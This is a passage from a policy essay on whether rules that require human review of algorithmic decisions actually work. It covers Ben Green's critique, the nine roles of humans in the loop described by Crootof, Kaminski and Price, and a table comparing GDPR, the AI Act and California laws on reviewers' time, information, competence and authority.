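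Her argument rests on speed and volume, so it doesn't apply to reviewing a mortgage refusal or a proposed change in interest rates. Official bodies have not dropped human review either. Human oversight is among the 12 sound practices for AI that the Financial Stability Board (2026) put out for consultation in June, as Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on 'sound' AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) notes. Members of an expert group that advises the Bank of England still consider a human in the loop a useful control on generative AI, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

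Holding the bank responsible to its supervisor protects depositors and the financial system better than it protects a customer with a complaint. In September, Colm Kincaid, a deputy governor in Ireland, addressed that gap by saying that institutions that use algorithms to allocate or prioritise should be able to explain the results, detect unequal effects and offer "meaningful human recourse", according to Mondaq's *FIG Top 5 At 5* (2026). When a loan is refused in the EU, Article 22 also applies, so the lender has to satisfy both its supervisor and the applicant.

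All these officials were discussing the firms they supervise or the public services they advise, not how central banks set interest rates. The closest thing to a legal duty of review for rate-setters is an Indian law unrelated to AI. Each member of the monetary policy committee, which Malhotra chairs, must write a statement of the reasons for their vote, and the Reserve Bank must publish it with the minutes 14 days after the meeting. A member who had simply accepted a model's figure would have to invent reasons or admit it. A language model could write the statement, but the other five members would have heard what the member argued.

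### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some forbid decisions made solely by a machine, while others require that officials keep the discretion to override it or that their involvement be meaningful. Green's first objection is that the policies assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, when most of the research he reviewed suggests that they can't do this reliably.

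He also objects that the policies make matters worse by legitimising faulty systems. An agency can answer criticism of a tool by pointing to the official who is free to overrule it. The company that sold the tool can say its output was only meant as advice, and both the company and the agency can blame the official if something goes wrong.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his sentence because the judge had seen his score from COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending whose maker kept its method secret. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores, provided that the scores do not determine the sentence and that judges receive a written warning about the scores' limits. The court did not require evidence that judges who read the warning use the scores any better.

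Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review that justification and decide whether to approve it through a democratic process.

An agency could test how well its reviewers catch errors by slipping 100 known errors into their ordinary files and counting how many they caught, correcting the rest before they affected anybody. If the reviewers caught 60, the true rate at which they catch such errors would probably lie between 50% and 70%. The result would overstate their performance if they knew the test was coming, or if the planted errors were much more common than real ones, since people are bad at watching for rare events. The agency would still learn more from the test than from a policy stating that a person is in charge. Article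 14 of the AI Act requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, but it does not require a trial to show that people do.

 

The field trials in Colorado and Wisconsin count against Green's first objection, but they show only that oversight can work, not that it usually does. This supports Green's proposal to test it in each place. The drawback of his rule is that while an agency gathers its evidence, people go on making the decisions without help, and nobody requires them to prove that they decide well. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied would have failed a test of that kind.

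### What the person is there to do

*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, partly answers Green. They argue that lawmakers tend to assume people are good at some things and machines at others, so adding a person to a machine gives the best of both. They call this a trap, because the combination has problems that neither has alone. They agree with Green up to this point.

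Unlike him, they also ask what the person might be for besides correcting errors, which is only one of the nine roles they describe. A person may also keep a service running when the software fails, give reasons that make a decision legitimate, or show respect for the people affected by listening to them. Other roles include bearing liability and slowing the process down. A judge who never improves on a formula's predictions may still listen well to a defendant.

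Slowing a process down takes little more than a mandatory pause, while correcting errors takes skill and evidence that the machine has not already used. A law that doesn't specify the person's role lets an institution claim success in whichever role is easiest to fill. The three professors therefore want lawmakers to choose the role, ask whether a person could perform it in practice, and regulate the person and the machine as one system.

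On that test, SB 1120 is fairly clear. The physician is there to catch wrongful denials and could lose their licence. Article 22 combines correction with a right to be heard. SB 947 is about correction, but an employer could comply by giving the job to someone who mainly signs the notice.

### Four things a reviewer needs

A person who is supposed to catch a machine's errors needs enough time for each case, information beyond the machine's answer, the competence to judge that answer, and the authority to reject it without being punished.

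| Rule | In force | Time | Information | Competence | Authority to refuse without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with guidelines | Yes | No | Guidelines: all relevant data | Guidelines only | Guidelines: power to change the decision; no protection |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Not stated; perhaps part of "support" | The system's limits and how to read its output | Yes, with training | Power to override; no protection |
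| California SB 1120 | Yes | No | The patient's history and circumstances | Yes, with a licence | The decision is the professional's; no protection |
| California SB 947 | From July 2027 | No | May be only the data behind the score | No | Employer can't use output the reviewer rejects; protection uncertain |
| Malhotra's and Makhlouf's statements | Expectations only | No | Ability to explain decisions | Directors should understand AI's limits | Ability to override; no protection |

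The laws cover the reviewer's competence and formal authority most fully, but they give the reviewer almost no protection. SB 947 bans retaliation against employees who help to enforce it. A manager demoted for refusing to corroborate a dismissal could try to rely on that ban, although the legislature clearly had in mind the worker facing dismissal. Nothing in the two European laws stops an employer from ranking reviewers by how seldom they overrule the software.

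The penalty for rejecting a recommendation can be much milder than a demotion. If a reviewer can accept a recommendation with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, a busy reviewer will reject fewer recommendations. Asking for a reason in both cases would remove that bias but add paperwork.

No rule in the table guarantees the reviewer enough time. California sets deadlines for insurers' reviews, but no minimum time for each one. Suppose a careful review takes ten minutes and a reviewer gets 160 files in an eight-hour day. She can review 48 carefully and sign off on the other 112 without a proper reading, or give each file three minutes. Either way, she can be competent, well informed and free to refuse, and still miss most of the errors she is there to catch.

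Lawmakers could cap the workload. For decades, the United States has barred laboratory staff who examine cervical smears for signs of cancer from reading more than 100 slides in 24 hours. The limit followed reports in the 1980s of laboratories that rushed their staff and missed cancers.
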